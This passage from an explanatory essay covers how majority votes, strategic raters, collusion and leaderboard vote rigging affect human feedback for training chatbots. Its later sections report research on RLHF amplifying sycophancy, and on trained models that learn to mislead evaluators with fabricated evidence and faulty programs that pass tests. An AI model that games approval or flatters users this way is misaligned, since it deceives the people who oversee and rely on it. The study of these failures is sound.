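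Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that strategic voting undoes the protection that requiring a unanimous vote to convict is meant to give innocent defendants. Here, passing a reply corresponds to convicting a defendant, and passing a harmful reply to convicting an innocent one.

A rater's vote is pivotal only if all the others, five in a panel of six, have voted "pass". If each of the five voted according to their own signal, those signals easily outweigh hers, so she should pass the reply even though it looks harmful to her. But if everyone reasons this way and always passes, the five "pass" votes carry no information, and she should block the reply. There is an equilibrium between these extremes in which each rater who sees harm votes "pass" with some probability s.

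To find s, write A for the probability that a rater passes a harmless reply and B for the probability that she passes a harmful one:

A = p + (1 − p)s

B = (1 − p) + ps.

Let q be how sure a rater must be that a reply is harmless before she wants to pass it. She is willing to mix her votes only if, when she sees harm and everyone else has voted "pass", passing and blocking look equally good to her. With n raters, this requires

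[(1 − p)/p] × (A/B)^(n − 1) = q/(1 − q).

The factor (1 − p)/p comes from her own signal of harm, and each of the other votes contributes A/B. If both mistakes are equally bad, q = 0.5 and the right-hand side is 1. Writing R for [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(n − 1)), the condition becomes A = R × B, so

s = [p − R(1 − p)] / [Rp − (1 − p)].

With three raters at p = 0.7, R is 1.53 and s is 0.31. Each rater then passes a harmful reply with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.31 = 0.52, and all three pass it with probability 0.52³ = 0.14. The table shows the same calculation for larger panels. In the last column, the raters vote informatively under simple majority rule, and a coin flip settles ties.

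| Raters | Votes "pass" despite seeing harm | Harmful replies passed | Harmless replies blocked | Either mistake under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14% | 50% | 22% |
| 6 | 65% | 19% | 48% | 16% |
| 9 | 77% | 20% | 48% | 10% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 23% | 47% | nearly 0% |

Adding raters makes the veto less protective. In a very large panel, almost everyone who sees harm votes "pass", and the share of harmful replies that pass approaches [(1 − p)/p]^(p/(2p − 1)), which is about 0.23 at p = 0.7.

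Feddersen and Pesendorfer conclude that many other rules, including simple majority, make both mistakes much less likely than the veto does. This doesn't hold for the smallest panels in the example. With three raters, the veto passes 14% of harmful replies and majority rule passes 22%. With five, majority rule makes both mistakes less often. It passes 16% of harmful replies and blocks 16% of harmless ones, while the veto passes 18% of harmful replies and blocks 49% of harmless ones.

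The veto is also less accurate overall than a single rater, since three strategic raters are right on 68% of replies. Coordination would hardly help, because under this rule no plan would make them right on more than 70% of replies. Two raters could always pass and leave the decision to the third, but the developer would then be paying three raters for one rater's judgement.

Requiring unanimity was the best rule in the earlier example because one "harmless" signal outweighed two signals of harm. Here all signals are equally strong, so that reason for letting one vote outweigh two does not apply.

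### Matching the threshold to the cost of a mistake

A veto makes more sense if passing a harmful reply is much worse than blocking a harmless one. With three raters at p = 0.7, a reply with two "pass" signals and one signal of harm is harmless with probability 70%. With three "pass" signals, the probability is 92.7%. If the minimum certainty the developer requires to release a reply is between these two values, she should require all three votes. Raters who share this standard will also vote informatively, because a rater who sees harm when the other two vote "pass" is only 70% sure that the reply is harmless.

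With six raters, the same reasoning supports a veto only if the developer wants to be between 96.7% and 99.4% sure. A developer who adds raters but keeps the veto adopts a much stricter standard, perhaps without noticing, and raters who don't share that standard have a reason to hold back their objections.

The developer can calculate the right threshold for her own project. In the example with accuracies of 90% and 60%, requiring all three "harmful" votes gave the highest accuracy but missed 27% of harmful replies, while a simple majority missed only 2.8%. Suppose missing a harmful reply costs c times as much as wrongly flagging a harmless one. The developer should flag a reply if c times the odds of harm exceeds 1. Two "harmful" votes and one "harmless" vote give odds of 0.84, and one "harmful" vote against two gives odds of 0.0625. This leads to the following rules:

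| Missing harm costs, relative to a false alarm | "Harmful" votes needed out of three |
|---|---|
| About the same, up to 1.2 times as much | 3 |
| Between 1.2 and 16 times as much | 2 |
| More than 16 times as much | 1 |

Raters who know the voting rule also need to know how bad the developer considers each kind of mistake. Suppose the developer flags a reply if any of three raters votes "harmful", because she considers missing a harmful reply 20 times worse than flagging a harmless one. Her raters think both mistakes are equally bad. A rater's vote then matters only if the other two voted "harmless". If the rater thinks those two reported what they saw, she should vote "harmless" even though the reply looks harmful to her. Raters who reason this way would cancel out the developer's caution while trying to help her.

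These models allow only two kinds of impression, but some dangers are more obvious than others. In Duggan and Martinelli's (1998) jury model, the evidence each juror perceives can vary continuously in strength, and unanimity is biased towards convicting the innocent only under certain conditions. As juries grow, the probability of a mistake approaches zero under every fixed threshold short of unanimity. It also approaches zero under unanimity if jurors can receive arbitrarily strong evidence of innocence. For labelling, the equivalent is near-certain evidence of harm. A rater who knows that bleach and vinegar produce chlorine gas will block the cleaning tip however many others have passed it, because votes from people who don't know this won't change her mind. A veto protects against dangers that at least one rater is sure to recognise, but does much less against those that leave everyone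 slightly uneasy.

### Whether people vote this way in experiments

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory with groups of three and six people. Each person received private evidence that was right 70% of the time, then voted under either majority rule or unanimity. In some sessions, the groups first took a nonbinding straw poll. Everyone in a group earned more if the group's decision was right.

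For votes without a straw poll, the theory predicts the same rates as in the table above. Under unanimity, it predicts that 31% of people in groups of three and 65% in groups of six will vote to convict although their own evidence indicates innocence. The observed rates were 36% and 48%. Under majority rule, the observed rates were about 6% and 21%.

People responded to the rule in the predicted direction, but going from three people to six raised the rate under unanimity by only 12 percentage points, about a third of the predicted 34. This shortfall has a large effect on the group's decision because a wrong conviction requires six mistaken votes. At the predicted rate, a group of six convicts an innocent defendant with probability 0.19. At the observed rate, if everyone whose evidence indicates guilt votes to convict, the probability is (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.48)⁶, or about 0.07. The same calculation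 for groups of three gives 0.17. On these figures, groups of six convict innocent defendants less often than groups of three, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict.

The groups' decisions contradicted the theory too, with fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. For sessions without a straw poll, Guarnaschelli and her colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the group decisions with a model in which people sometimes make mistakes, but less often when the mistakes have worse consequences. So a theory can describe individual voters fairly well and still be a poor guide to which rule the developer should choose.

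It is also unclear whether the participants reasoned about pivotal votes. Someone who dislikes standing in the group's way would also vote to convict more often under unanimity. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, tested more directly whether voters draw the right conclusion from being pivotal. For example, a rater might vote alongside two programs that always flag harmful replies and sometimes flag harmless ones. Her vote decides the result only if the programs disagree, and in that case the reply must be harmless, so she should vote "harmless" whatever she sees.

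In Esponda and Vespa's 2012 working paper, between 50% and 80% of participants failed to vote in the best way, depending on the feedback they received. The mistake persisted despite experience and hints about when their vote would decide the result. Participants mainly had trouble learning from an event they had to imagine, and did better when the event had actually happened.

*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* (2022) supports this explanation. It compared juries whose members voted at the same time with juries whose members voted in turn. People who could see earlier votes used the information in them, but people who voted at the same time didn't reliably use what they could have inferred from being pivotal.

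Other results are more favourable to the theory. In experiments for his dissertation, *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward found that many people voted as if they understood pivotality in several versions of the jury game. In another version they mostly failed to, perhaps because they had to draw conclusions from strategies that seemed counterintuitive. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) didn't tell voters how reliable their evidence was and still found strategic voting similar to that in earlier experiments. Their experiment is closer to the situation raters face, since nobody can tell a rater how often a harmless reply will look harmful to her.

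The experiments suggest that the voting rule can change people's votes, but that the formulas don't reliably predict by how much. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen says the theory identifies an incentive to vote in a particular way and is "not a claim about how people actually reason". He also says there are several reasons why his result isn't enough to recommend abolishing unanimous verdicts, including that real jurors talk to each other.

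### Letting raters talk before they vote

Raters who want the same result can share what they know before they vote. Suppose three raters with p = 0.7 announce what they saw, and two saw no harm while one saw harm. All three now know that the reply is harmless with probability 70%. If they consider both mistakes equally bad, they all vote to pass it, including the rater who saw harm. Their accuracy is 78.4% under either majority rule or a veto, since the final vote is always unanimous. None of them gains by lying about what she saw, because that would only mislead people who want the same result.

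*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) gives general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium if jurors can communicate in a limited way, such as through a straw poll. One condition is that jurors want sufficiently similar things. Suppose instead that one rater won't pass a reply unless she is 95% sure it is harmless, while the other two require only 50%. Under majority rule, she has a reason to report harm in the straw poll whatever she saw, because her report may persuade the others to block the reply.

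Coughlan also restores sincere voting by allowing mistrials. In most American criminal trials, a jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and if it stays divided, the prosecution may retry the case before a new jury. A developer can imitate this by accepting a label only if all three raters agree and sending any split item to three new raters.

In the example with p = 0.7, a panel is unanimous on 37% of replies, and 92.7% of unanimous labels are right. If the other two raters vote "pass" and the third sees harm, voting "pass" would give the right label 70% of the time. Voting "harmful" would split the panel and send the reply to new panels, whose eventual label will be right 92.7% of the time, so she votes "harmful". If the other two vote "harmful" and she also sees harm, that label is already 92.7% likely to be right. A new panel would add cost without improving accuracy,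 so she again does best to report what she sees.

The procedure takes about 8.1 votes per reply on average, fewer than a nine-rater majority vote, and its labels are more accurate (92.7% compared with 90.1%). Coughlan proves that in such sincere equilibria, a unanimity rule avoids errors better than any other rule. But the new raters' errors must be independent. If only 30% of the pool know about chlorine gas and the rest vote "harmless", a panel that agrees about the cleaning tip will be wrong 92.7% of the time, no matter how many split panels came before it.

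Many developers would send a split item to an expert instead. Under the same assumptions, informative voting by the three raters is an equilibrium no matter how accurate the expert is, so the developer can change experts without giving the raters a new reason to vote strategically.

Experiments give clearer support for communication before a vote than for any particular voting rule. In Guarnaschelli and her colleagues' straw polls, most people revealed their private evidence truthfully. Goeree and Yariv, in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), let groups of nine exchange messages freely before they voted by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. The three rules led to significantly different decisions when groups could not exchange messages, roughly as the theory predicts. Allowing messages reduced those differences and improved decisions under every rule.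 People consistently shared their private information, even when their interests partly conflicted.

For labelling, the larger benefit may be that raters can give reasons as well as votes. If 30% of raters know that bleach and vinegar are dangerous together, a panel of five includes at least one of them 83% of the time. If she can convince the others, the panel labels the reply correctly just as often, compared with 16% of the time for a majority vote without discussion. But she may not convince them, and a confident colleague who is wrong could talk her out of her vote.

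Discussion also makes the final votes useless as independent evidence. To keep some independent evidence, the developer can collect a blind vote from each rater, then show all the votes at once and invite reasons, and then collect a second vote. She should store both rounds, because the blind votes let her estimate each rater's accuracy, and items where many raters changed their minds may involve a danger that most of them had missed.

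### How far this applies to paid raters

A rater can reason about pivotal votes only if she knows or can guess how many people rate the item, how the developer combines their votes, and roughly how often the others are right. She must also care about the label. Raters may not meet all of these conditions. Someone who judges hundreds of replies a day for a flat fee and never sees a final label has little reason to think about the other raters' votes. No experiment seems to have tested pivotal reasoning among people paid to label data for AI systems. The jury experiments paid participants according to the group's decision, which labelling projects may not do.

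A developer could create the problem by paying all three raters a bonus whenever their majority label matches the answer to a gold question. In the example with accuracies of 90% and 60%, each rater can earn more by ignoring her signal and voting "harmless", as long as neither of the others does the same. Paying each rater for her own correct answers avoids this, because a rater who sees harm is right 69% of the time if she votes "harmful", however the others vote.

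Group bonuses also weaken the incentive to read carefully. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2016) point out in *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition* that when information is costly, voters have less reason to acquire it as the group grows. Suppose harmful and harmless replies are equally common, and a rater is right 70% of the time if she reads the reply and 50% if she guesses. If the other members of her panel read carefully, her vote decides the label 42% of the time in a panel of three, so reading raises the chance of a right majority label by 0.42 × 0.2, or 8.4 percentage points. In a panel of nine, reading raises that chance by only 2.7 points. If everyone earns a dollar for each right label and she values the effort of reading at five cents, she will read in the small panel and guess in the large one.

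Pivotal reasoning seems most likely where raters know the rule and have a stake in the outcome, such as a committee of safety specialists in which any member can block a release. A rater called in to break a tie is in a similar position, except that she knows the others disagreed and doesn't have to imagine it. People draw conclusions more easily from actual events than from hypothetical ones. If she takes the split into account, her vote reflects more than her own signal, and a developer who treats it as a third independent signal will count the evidence from the first two votes twice.

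A tie-breaker who knows she holds the deciding vote may also vote differently for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Davenport and Winet found in *Pivotal voting* that the chance to tip a group's decision skews votes in juries and other groups. Tie-breakers should therefore receive split items mixed in with ordinary ones, without being told which are which.

The simplest precaution is to ask each rater for her own judgement of the reply and choose the threshold afterwards. If raters have to know the rule, the developer can test whether it affects their votes. She divides the raters at random into two halves and gives both the same items, but tells one half that two "harmful" votes will block a reply and the other that one is enough. With 400 votes in each half, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than seven percentage points in the share of "harmful" votes, although the margin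 is wider if each rater casts many votes. What she tells each half must be true, so she has to count each half's votes under the rule she gave that half.

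## Protecting the labels from raters who want to steer the model

In the cases so far, the raters who cared about the result all wanted the same one. But a campaigner may want a chatbot to argue for her cause, and an employee of an AI developer may want the company's model to top a public ranking. Such raters don't always mean harm. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so their feedback trains the chatbot to mention it less. A low-income student who understood this would have a good reason to exaggerate her preference for replies that mention the grant.

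A rater who wants to steer the model can't gain by voting against her own preference if there are two answers and the vote settles only one item. Suppose five raters choose between replies A and B, and she prefers A. If the other four are evenly split, her vote decides the label, so she should vote for A. Otherwise, her vote changes nothing. Voting for A is therefore never worse than voting for B. Unlike a rater who is unsure whether a reply is harmful, she learns nothing useful from a split among the others, because she already knows which reply she prefers.

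Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that voting remains strategyproof over many questions if a separate vote settles each one and if an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. But users ask a chatbot questions that nobody has voted on, so the developer pools the votes into one reward model. A vote on one pair of replies can then affect the scores of other replies.

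### How a vote on one pair affects another

Suppose a user asks whether her town should allow a wind farm. Reply A argues for it, reply B argues against it, and reply C is muddled. Five raters compare every pair. Three prefer A to B, two prefer B to A, and all five think C is the worst. The two who prefer B then decide to vote for C over A.

| Comparison | Honest votes | After two raters misreport |
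|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3–2 | 3–2 |
| A against C | 5–0 | 3–2 |
| B against C | 5–0 | 5–0 |
| Total votes for A, B and C | 8, 7, 0 | 6, 7, 2 |

B now has the most votes in total, although a majority still prefers A to B. The total matters because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, standard preference learning ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers a reply to the alternatives. The result holds when data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the reward model can give each reply any score.

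*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the reply with more votes across all its comparisons gets the higher score. Training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted share of votes, averaged over its opponents, equals the share it actually received, and a higher score always means a higher predicted share. With honest votes, A's score is 0.41 above B's. After the misreporting, B's score is 0.31 above A's, and the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% of them voted for A over B.

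Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive to misreport from known results about Borda voting, not from watching raters. The incentive also depends on how the developer uses the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled training is strategyproof if raters always vote for the reply they prefer, the deployed model faces the same mix of pairs as in training, and the model chooses between the two replies in each pair with the probabilities it has learned.

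Suppose B is worth 1 to its supporters, A is worth 0.5 and C is worth 0. Their false votes gain them 0.09 when the model chooses between A and B. But they lose 0.11 when it chooses between A and C, and 0.18 when it chooses between B and C, because C now wins more often. RLHF instead pushes a chatbot towards the highest-scoring reply, so users mostly see B, and its supporters rarely lose anything by promoting C.

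Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would make the misreporting in this example fail, because A still beats both of the others 3–2. Halpern and colleagues note that this step changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Copeland isn't strategyproof either. Suppose one of A's three supporters honestly ranked C first, A second and B third. If B's supporters vote for C over A, C beats A 3–2. A still beats B and B still beats C, so A loses its lead and all three replies tie with one win each.

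Someone who controls which replies raters compare can change the ranking even if every rater votes honestly. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that raters can influence the result through the comparisons they supply as well as through their labels. In the wind farm example, suppose somebody adds a slightly clumsier copy of B, and all five raters vote honestly. A gets three votes against B, three against the copy and five against C, or 11 in total. B gets two votes against A, five against the copy and five against C, or 12 in total, and overtakes A. This could also happen by accident, since language models often produce several versions of the same answer.

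### How much damage one rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a model with k raters who each label a fixed set of pairs of replies. A reply has known features, such as its length, and each rater gives each feature a weight. The reply's value to her is the weighted sum of its features. An honest rater votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula with her true weights, so she usually chooses the reply she values more. A strategic rater can vote as though she had any other weights. The developer wants to maximise welfare, the average value of the chatbot's behaviour to the raters.

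For one recently proposed training method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case reduce welfare from nearly its maximum to almost nothing, even if every rater labels a very large number of pairs. In the proof, she strongly disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone, including her.

In a simplified example, nine of ten raters give long replies a weight of +1, one gives them −1, and nobody cares about bullet points. The chatbot can give a long reply without bullet points or a short one with them. The raters' weights add up to 8 for the long reply and 0 for the short one. But the tenth rater chooses the reply with bullet points in every comparison that has one. Someone with a weight of 1 on a feature chooses the reply that has it only 73% of the time, so the developer's software would infer that her weight on bullet points is very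 large. If it estimates that weight at 9, the short reply's total is 9 against 8 for the long one, and the chatbot gives the short reply. Average welfare falls from 0.8 to 0, while the tenth rater's value rises from −1 to 0.

A strategyproof method would prevent this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. With ten raters, that is 10%. Their proof treats training as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

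A rule that always picks one rater's favourite reply does badly if that reply is worth 1 to her and 0 to the other nine raters, while another reply is worth 0.99 to all ten. Average welfare is then 0.1 instead of 0.99. A rule that only chooses between two fixed replies does badly if both are nearly worthless and a third is good. The rule for a single pair avoids this second problem only because there is no third reply.

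Wojtowicz and colleagues study random dictatorship, which draws a rater at random for each question and answers as she would. It is strategyproof in their model, but it can lose nearly all the achievable welfare if a small group cares intensely about something everyone else mildly opposes. On four datasets of real choices, including the chatbot comparisons in Community Alignment, it lost only a limited fraction, so real preferences may be much less extreme than in that example.

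### Using medians to limit exaggeration

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each rater's weights separately and taking the median for each feature. In the bullet-point example, the median weight is +1 for length and 0 for bullet points, so the long reply wins however much the tenth rater exaggerates. The full method also allows for uncertainty about the weights. It considers all the weights compatible with each rater's votes, computes the range of possible medians, and selects the behaviour that does best under the least favourable median.

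With n comparisons per rater and d features, the most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving the possible gain takes four times as many comparisons from each rater. With k raters, the bound on lost welfare has one part proportional to √(d/k), which shrinks as raters are added, and another proportional to k√(d/n), which grows. To keep the second part from growing when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons.

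Few datasets have enough votes per person for this. PRISM, for example, has about 18 comparisons per person. Even with only 15 features, √(d/n) would be 0.91, so the guarantee would be weak.

The guarantee also assumes that the features capture everything raters care about, and that the developer can learn from the pairs what raters think of every behaviour a false report might produce. She must also be able to adjust each feature of the chatbot's average behaviour independently. Taking the median is then much like holding a separate vote on each feature. Otherwise, a rater may be able to change one feature by exaggerating their view on another. In the bullet-point example, the features can't be adjusted independently because the only short reply has bullet points, although the median happens to work there.

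A median also doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. If 80% of students slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant and 20% badly need to, the median weight is negative, so the chatbot leaves the grant out.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, offer a weaker guarantee, which limits the influence of groups but doesn't remove an individual's incentive to misreport. They group raters by their favourite reply. If a group makes up a share w of the raters, then no matter how it votes, the chatbot gives its favourite reply with probability at most

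γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ + γ₂ = 1 and γ₁ is above 0.

If γ₁ is 1, a group with 20% of the raters gets its favourite reply at most 20% of the time. If γ₁ is 0.5, the limit is 60%. Standard RLHF has no such limit. When there are two possible replies and the chatbot isn't penalised for drifting from its earlier behaviour, it always gives the reply that 51% of raters prefer.

The method needs only pooled votes, not a record of who cast each one, but the sizes of the groups can't always be worked out from pooled votes. If half the raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every comparison is tied. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Half the raters have A as their favourite in the first case and none do in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out all the group sizes that could have produced the votes and choose the chatbot's behaviour to suit those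 sizes.

### Raters who vote together

A group of raters that coordinates its votes can also corrupt the majority labels directly. Each rater who switches sides reduces the majority's lead by two votes. If the vote would have been unanimous, changing the label takes three switches on a panel of five and five on a panel of nine. If it would have been 3–2 or 5–4, one switch is enough.

The next table assumes that honest raters are right 80% of the time and make errors independently, and that colluding raters always vote for the wrong answer.

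| Colluding raters on the panel | Majority of five is right | Majority of nine is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 1 | 81.9% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 51.2% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 0% | 65.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

Colluding raters control fewer labels when the developer assigns raters to items at random. Suppose a colluding group casts 10% of the votes on 1,000 items, with five votes per item. If raters can choose their items, the group can put three members on each of 166 items and decide all of those labels. Under random assignment, the group has a majority on only about nine items and can't choose which labels to corrupt, though the majority vote's overall accuracy still falls from 94.2% to 86.2%.

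With nine votes per item, a group of raters can decide 180 labels if they choose their items, but they have a majority on only about one item if items are assigned at random. Larger panels therefore protect the labels only if raters can't choose their items.

Random assignment is less effective when few raters qualify for the work. If only 12 raters speak a language and four of them collude, those four have a majority on 15% of randomly drawn panels of five.

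A careful group would also misreport only on the topic it cares about. If that topic covers 1% of items, a member who always votes wrongly on it and is 80% accurate otherwise has an overall accuracy of 79.2%, which looks normal. To detect this, the developer needs gold questions on each sensitive topic. Unusually high agreement on a topic is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove collusion, because honest raters who make the same mistakes also agree.

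### When a split vote is better evidence than a unanimous one

The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that tried capital cases, had a rule that the accused went free if all the judges voted to convict. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan explains this rule as a defence against capture, in which someone powerful controls the judges. A captured court convicts unanimously whether or not the accused is guilty, so a single dissenting vote is a sign that the judges were not controlled.

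The same calculation works for labels. Suppose someone who wants dangerous replies to pass controls entire panels, and a share λ of panels is captured. Captured panels always vote "harmless" unanimously. On free panels, n raters vote independently and are each right with probability p. A unanimous "harmless" vote then multiplies the odds that the reply is harmless by

[(1 − λ)pⁿ + λ] / [(1 − λ)(1 − p)ⁿ + λ].

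With five raters at p = 0.8 and no captured panels, a unanimous vote for "harmless" multiplies the odds that the item is harmless by 1,024. A 4–1 vote multiplies them by 64, however many panels are captured, because a captured panel can't produce a 4–1 vote. Once about 0.5% of panels are captured, the 4–1 vote is the stronger evidence. At 1%, the factor for a unanimous vote falls to 32, and at 10%, a unanimous vote is slightly weaker evidence than a 3–2 split.

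With nine raters and 1% of panels captured, the factor for a unanimous vote is only 14, because nine free raters seldom all agree and captured panels therefore produce a larger share of the unanimous votes.

In all these cases, a unanimous vote still makes "harmless" more likely. The Sanhedrin could acquit after a unanimous vote to convict because it demanded very strong evidence before convicting. A developer might likewise release a reply only if the votes multiply the odds that it is harmless by at least 50. If 1% of five-rater panels were captured, that developer would accept a 4–1 vote but send a unanimous one to an expert.

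Assigning raters at random largely removes the problem. If 10% of a large pool colludes, only one in 100,000 randomly drawn panels of five consists entirely of colluders, far below one in 200. There is more reason to suspect a unanimous vote when a single contractor supplies the whole panel and could tell its raters how to vote, or when volunteers choose their own items.

Dewan argues that refusing to convict on a unanimous vote deters capture, because any other verdict is harder to force. The argument is less convincing for labelling, because a colluding group can have one member dissent. So experts should also check some of the 4–1 votes.

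### Manipulating public votes

Public rankings are more exposed, because the organisers don't choose who votes. Three research teams have tested how easily someone could manipulate Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on visitors' votes. Their results come from simulations, so they show what false votes could do but not how often anyone has tried.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred false votes, less than 0.1% of the total, could raise a model's rank. Chatbot Arena has more than 190 models, so only about 1% of new comparisons involve any given one. But the site computes all the ratings together, so votes on other models can also change that model's rank, just as votes on reply C changed the ranking of A and B.

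*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that promoting or demoting a model takes roughly a thousand votes if the site has no defences. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), each of three test models moved by more than four places when 10% of votes were adversarial. That paper attributes this to the lack of quality controls, such as verifying who the voters are and checking that they pay attention.

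*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes work with the site's developers on defences, including logins and tests that block automated voting. By the paper's own analysis, these make an attack substantially more expensive, but not impossible.

Feedback buttons inside a chatbot could have the same weakness, because a group with many accounts can choose which replies it votes on. A company that trains on this feedback can limit how much any one account contributes. It can also recruit raters and randomly assign them a sample of the same replies. If the two sets of votes differ sharply on one topic, the company should check where the users' votes came from before training on them, though users may just have different tastes from the recruited raters.

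## Training a model on the majority's labels

Even if nobody manipulates the votes, some majority labels will be wrong. Random errors mostly mean that the developer needs more data. But if the errors follow a pattern, the reward model learns it, and the next stage of training leads the model to produce more of the kinds of replies that fooled the raters.

### What random errors cost

Suppose error-free labels would show that cleaning tips that mention opening a window win 60% of their comparisons. If each label instead has the same chance e of naming the wrong winner, the tips win a share of

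0.6 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × e = 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 2e).

At e = 0.25 that is 55%, so the lead over one half is half as large. Chance fluctuations in a measured share shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many labels. In general, the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times at e = 0.1 and 25 times at e = 0.4.

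Voting lowers e but requires more votes per label. If raters are independent and each is right 75% of the time, a model learns about as much from 4,000 single votes as from 1,000 error-free labels. Matching that with panels of three takes about 2,120 majority labels, or 6,350 votes. The panels are still cheaper overall if producing an item costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a vote.

With enough data, errors of this kind don't change the ranking of replies, because they pull every reply's average share of wins towards one half by the same factor. They do shrink the gaps between scores, so the chatbot changes less in the last stage of training. The developer can offset much of this by weakening the penalty for drifting from the chatbot's earlier behaviour.

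### How optimisation amplifies a shared error

Suppose 70% of raters prefer cleaning tips that involve mixing bleach with vinegar over safe ones, because these tips read well and the raters don't know that the mixture produces chlorine gas. A reward model trained on individual votes scores such a tip ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than a safe one. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the raters' mistake.

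In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × score) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β is larger if the penalty for drifting is weaker. If 10% of the chatbot's tips recommended the mixture before training, the share afterwards is:

| β | Tips that recommend the mixture |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% |
| 1 | 21% |
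| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 88% |

The raters' preference stayed at 70% throughout. If the raters' errors had been purely random, the safe tips would have kept their lead, and the same training would have made the dangerous ones rarer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that optimisation makes a chatbot more sycophantic exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(β × score) than correcting ones, where β increases with the strength of optimisation. With weak optimisation, it is enough to compare average scores. With strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can make the chatbot more sycophantic even if correcting replies score higher on average.

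They also show that, if the Bradley–Terry formula fits raters' preferences, agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of an agreeing reply beating a correcting one are positive. Agreeing replies can win most votes without meeting this condition. Suppose an agreeing reply wins 60% of votes against each of nine corrections and 1% against a tenth, unusually clear correction. It wins 54% of all votes, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the corrections score slightly higher on average.

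Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

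They then used best-of-N selection, which draws N replies from a chatbot and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N made the selected replies more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment supports the account of amplification, but they didn't examine the votes behind the reward models, so it can't show how much of the gap came from raters.

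A rater may prefer a reply that repeats the user's misconception because she shares it, and this is most likely when she wrote the question herself. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect more sycophancy when people rate replies to their own questions than when other people rate them, but they don't test this.

### Do models learn to mislead raters?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model for approval makes its mistakes harder to notice. They used two tasks with known right answers: answering questions about long passages and arguing for the answer, and writing computer programs. The team hired 35 people with reading experience to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

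After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The next table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, for items that the models got wrong before and after training.

| Task | What training rewarded | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Score from a model of people's judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
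| Questions | Score from a model of Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent as much time as before or slightly more.

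An increase like this can make a majority vote accept more wrong answers than a single rater would, instead of fewer. If each rater independently had a 41.0% chance of being fooled by any wrong answer, a majority of five would accept 33% of wrong answers. At 65.1%, it would accept 77%.

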